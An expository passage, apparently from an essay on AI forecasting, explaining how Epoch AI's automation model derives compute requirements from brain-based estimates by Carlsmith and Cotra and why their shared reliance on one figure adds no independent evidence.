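Forecasters still use the brain as a reference point. To simulate an economy in which AI gradually takes over more tasks, Epoch AI's researchers need to know how much computing each task takes. For the easiest tasks, they start from programs that read printed characters, which need about 10^15 FLOP per year, or only about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s.

For the hardest tasks they have no program to measure, so they use Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year. They then raise it to 10^24 FLOP per year, about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, because they consider the brain highly efficient. Yudkowsky would have lowered the estimate instead.

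The researchers estimate that about 10^28 FLOP per year was available for running AI at the start of 2025. That is enough for 10,000 AI workers at the hardest tasks with their adjusted figure, or about 300,000 with Carlsmith's. They treat their figure as very uncertain, and users of the model can set it anywhere from about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The estimate of the computing needed to train an AI that can do every task is also based indirectly on the brain. The researchers took their default of 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra, who had built her main estimates on the same 10^15 figure. If that figure is wrong, Cotra's, Epoch AI's and Shiller's estimates are all wrong, so their shared use of it is no extra evidence that it is right.
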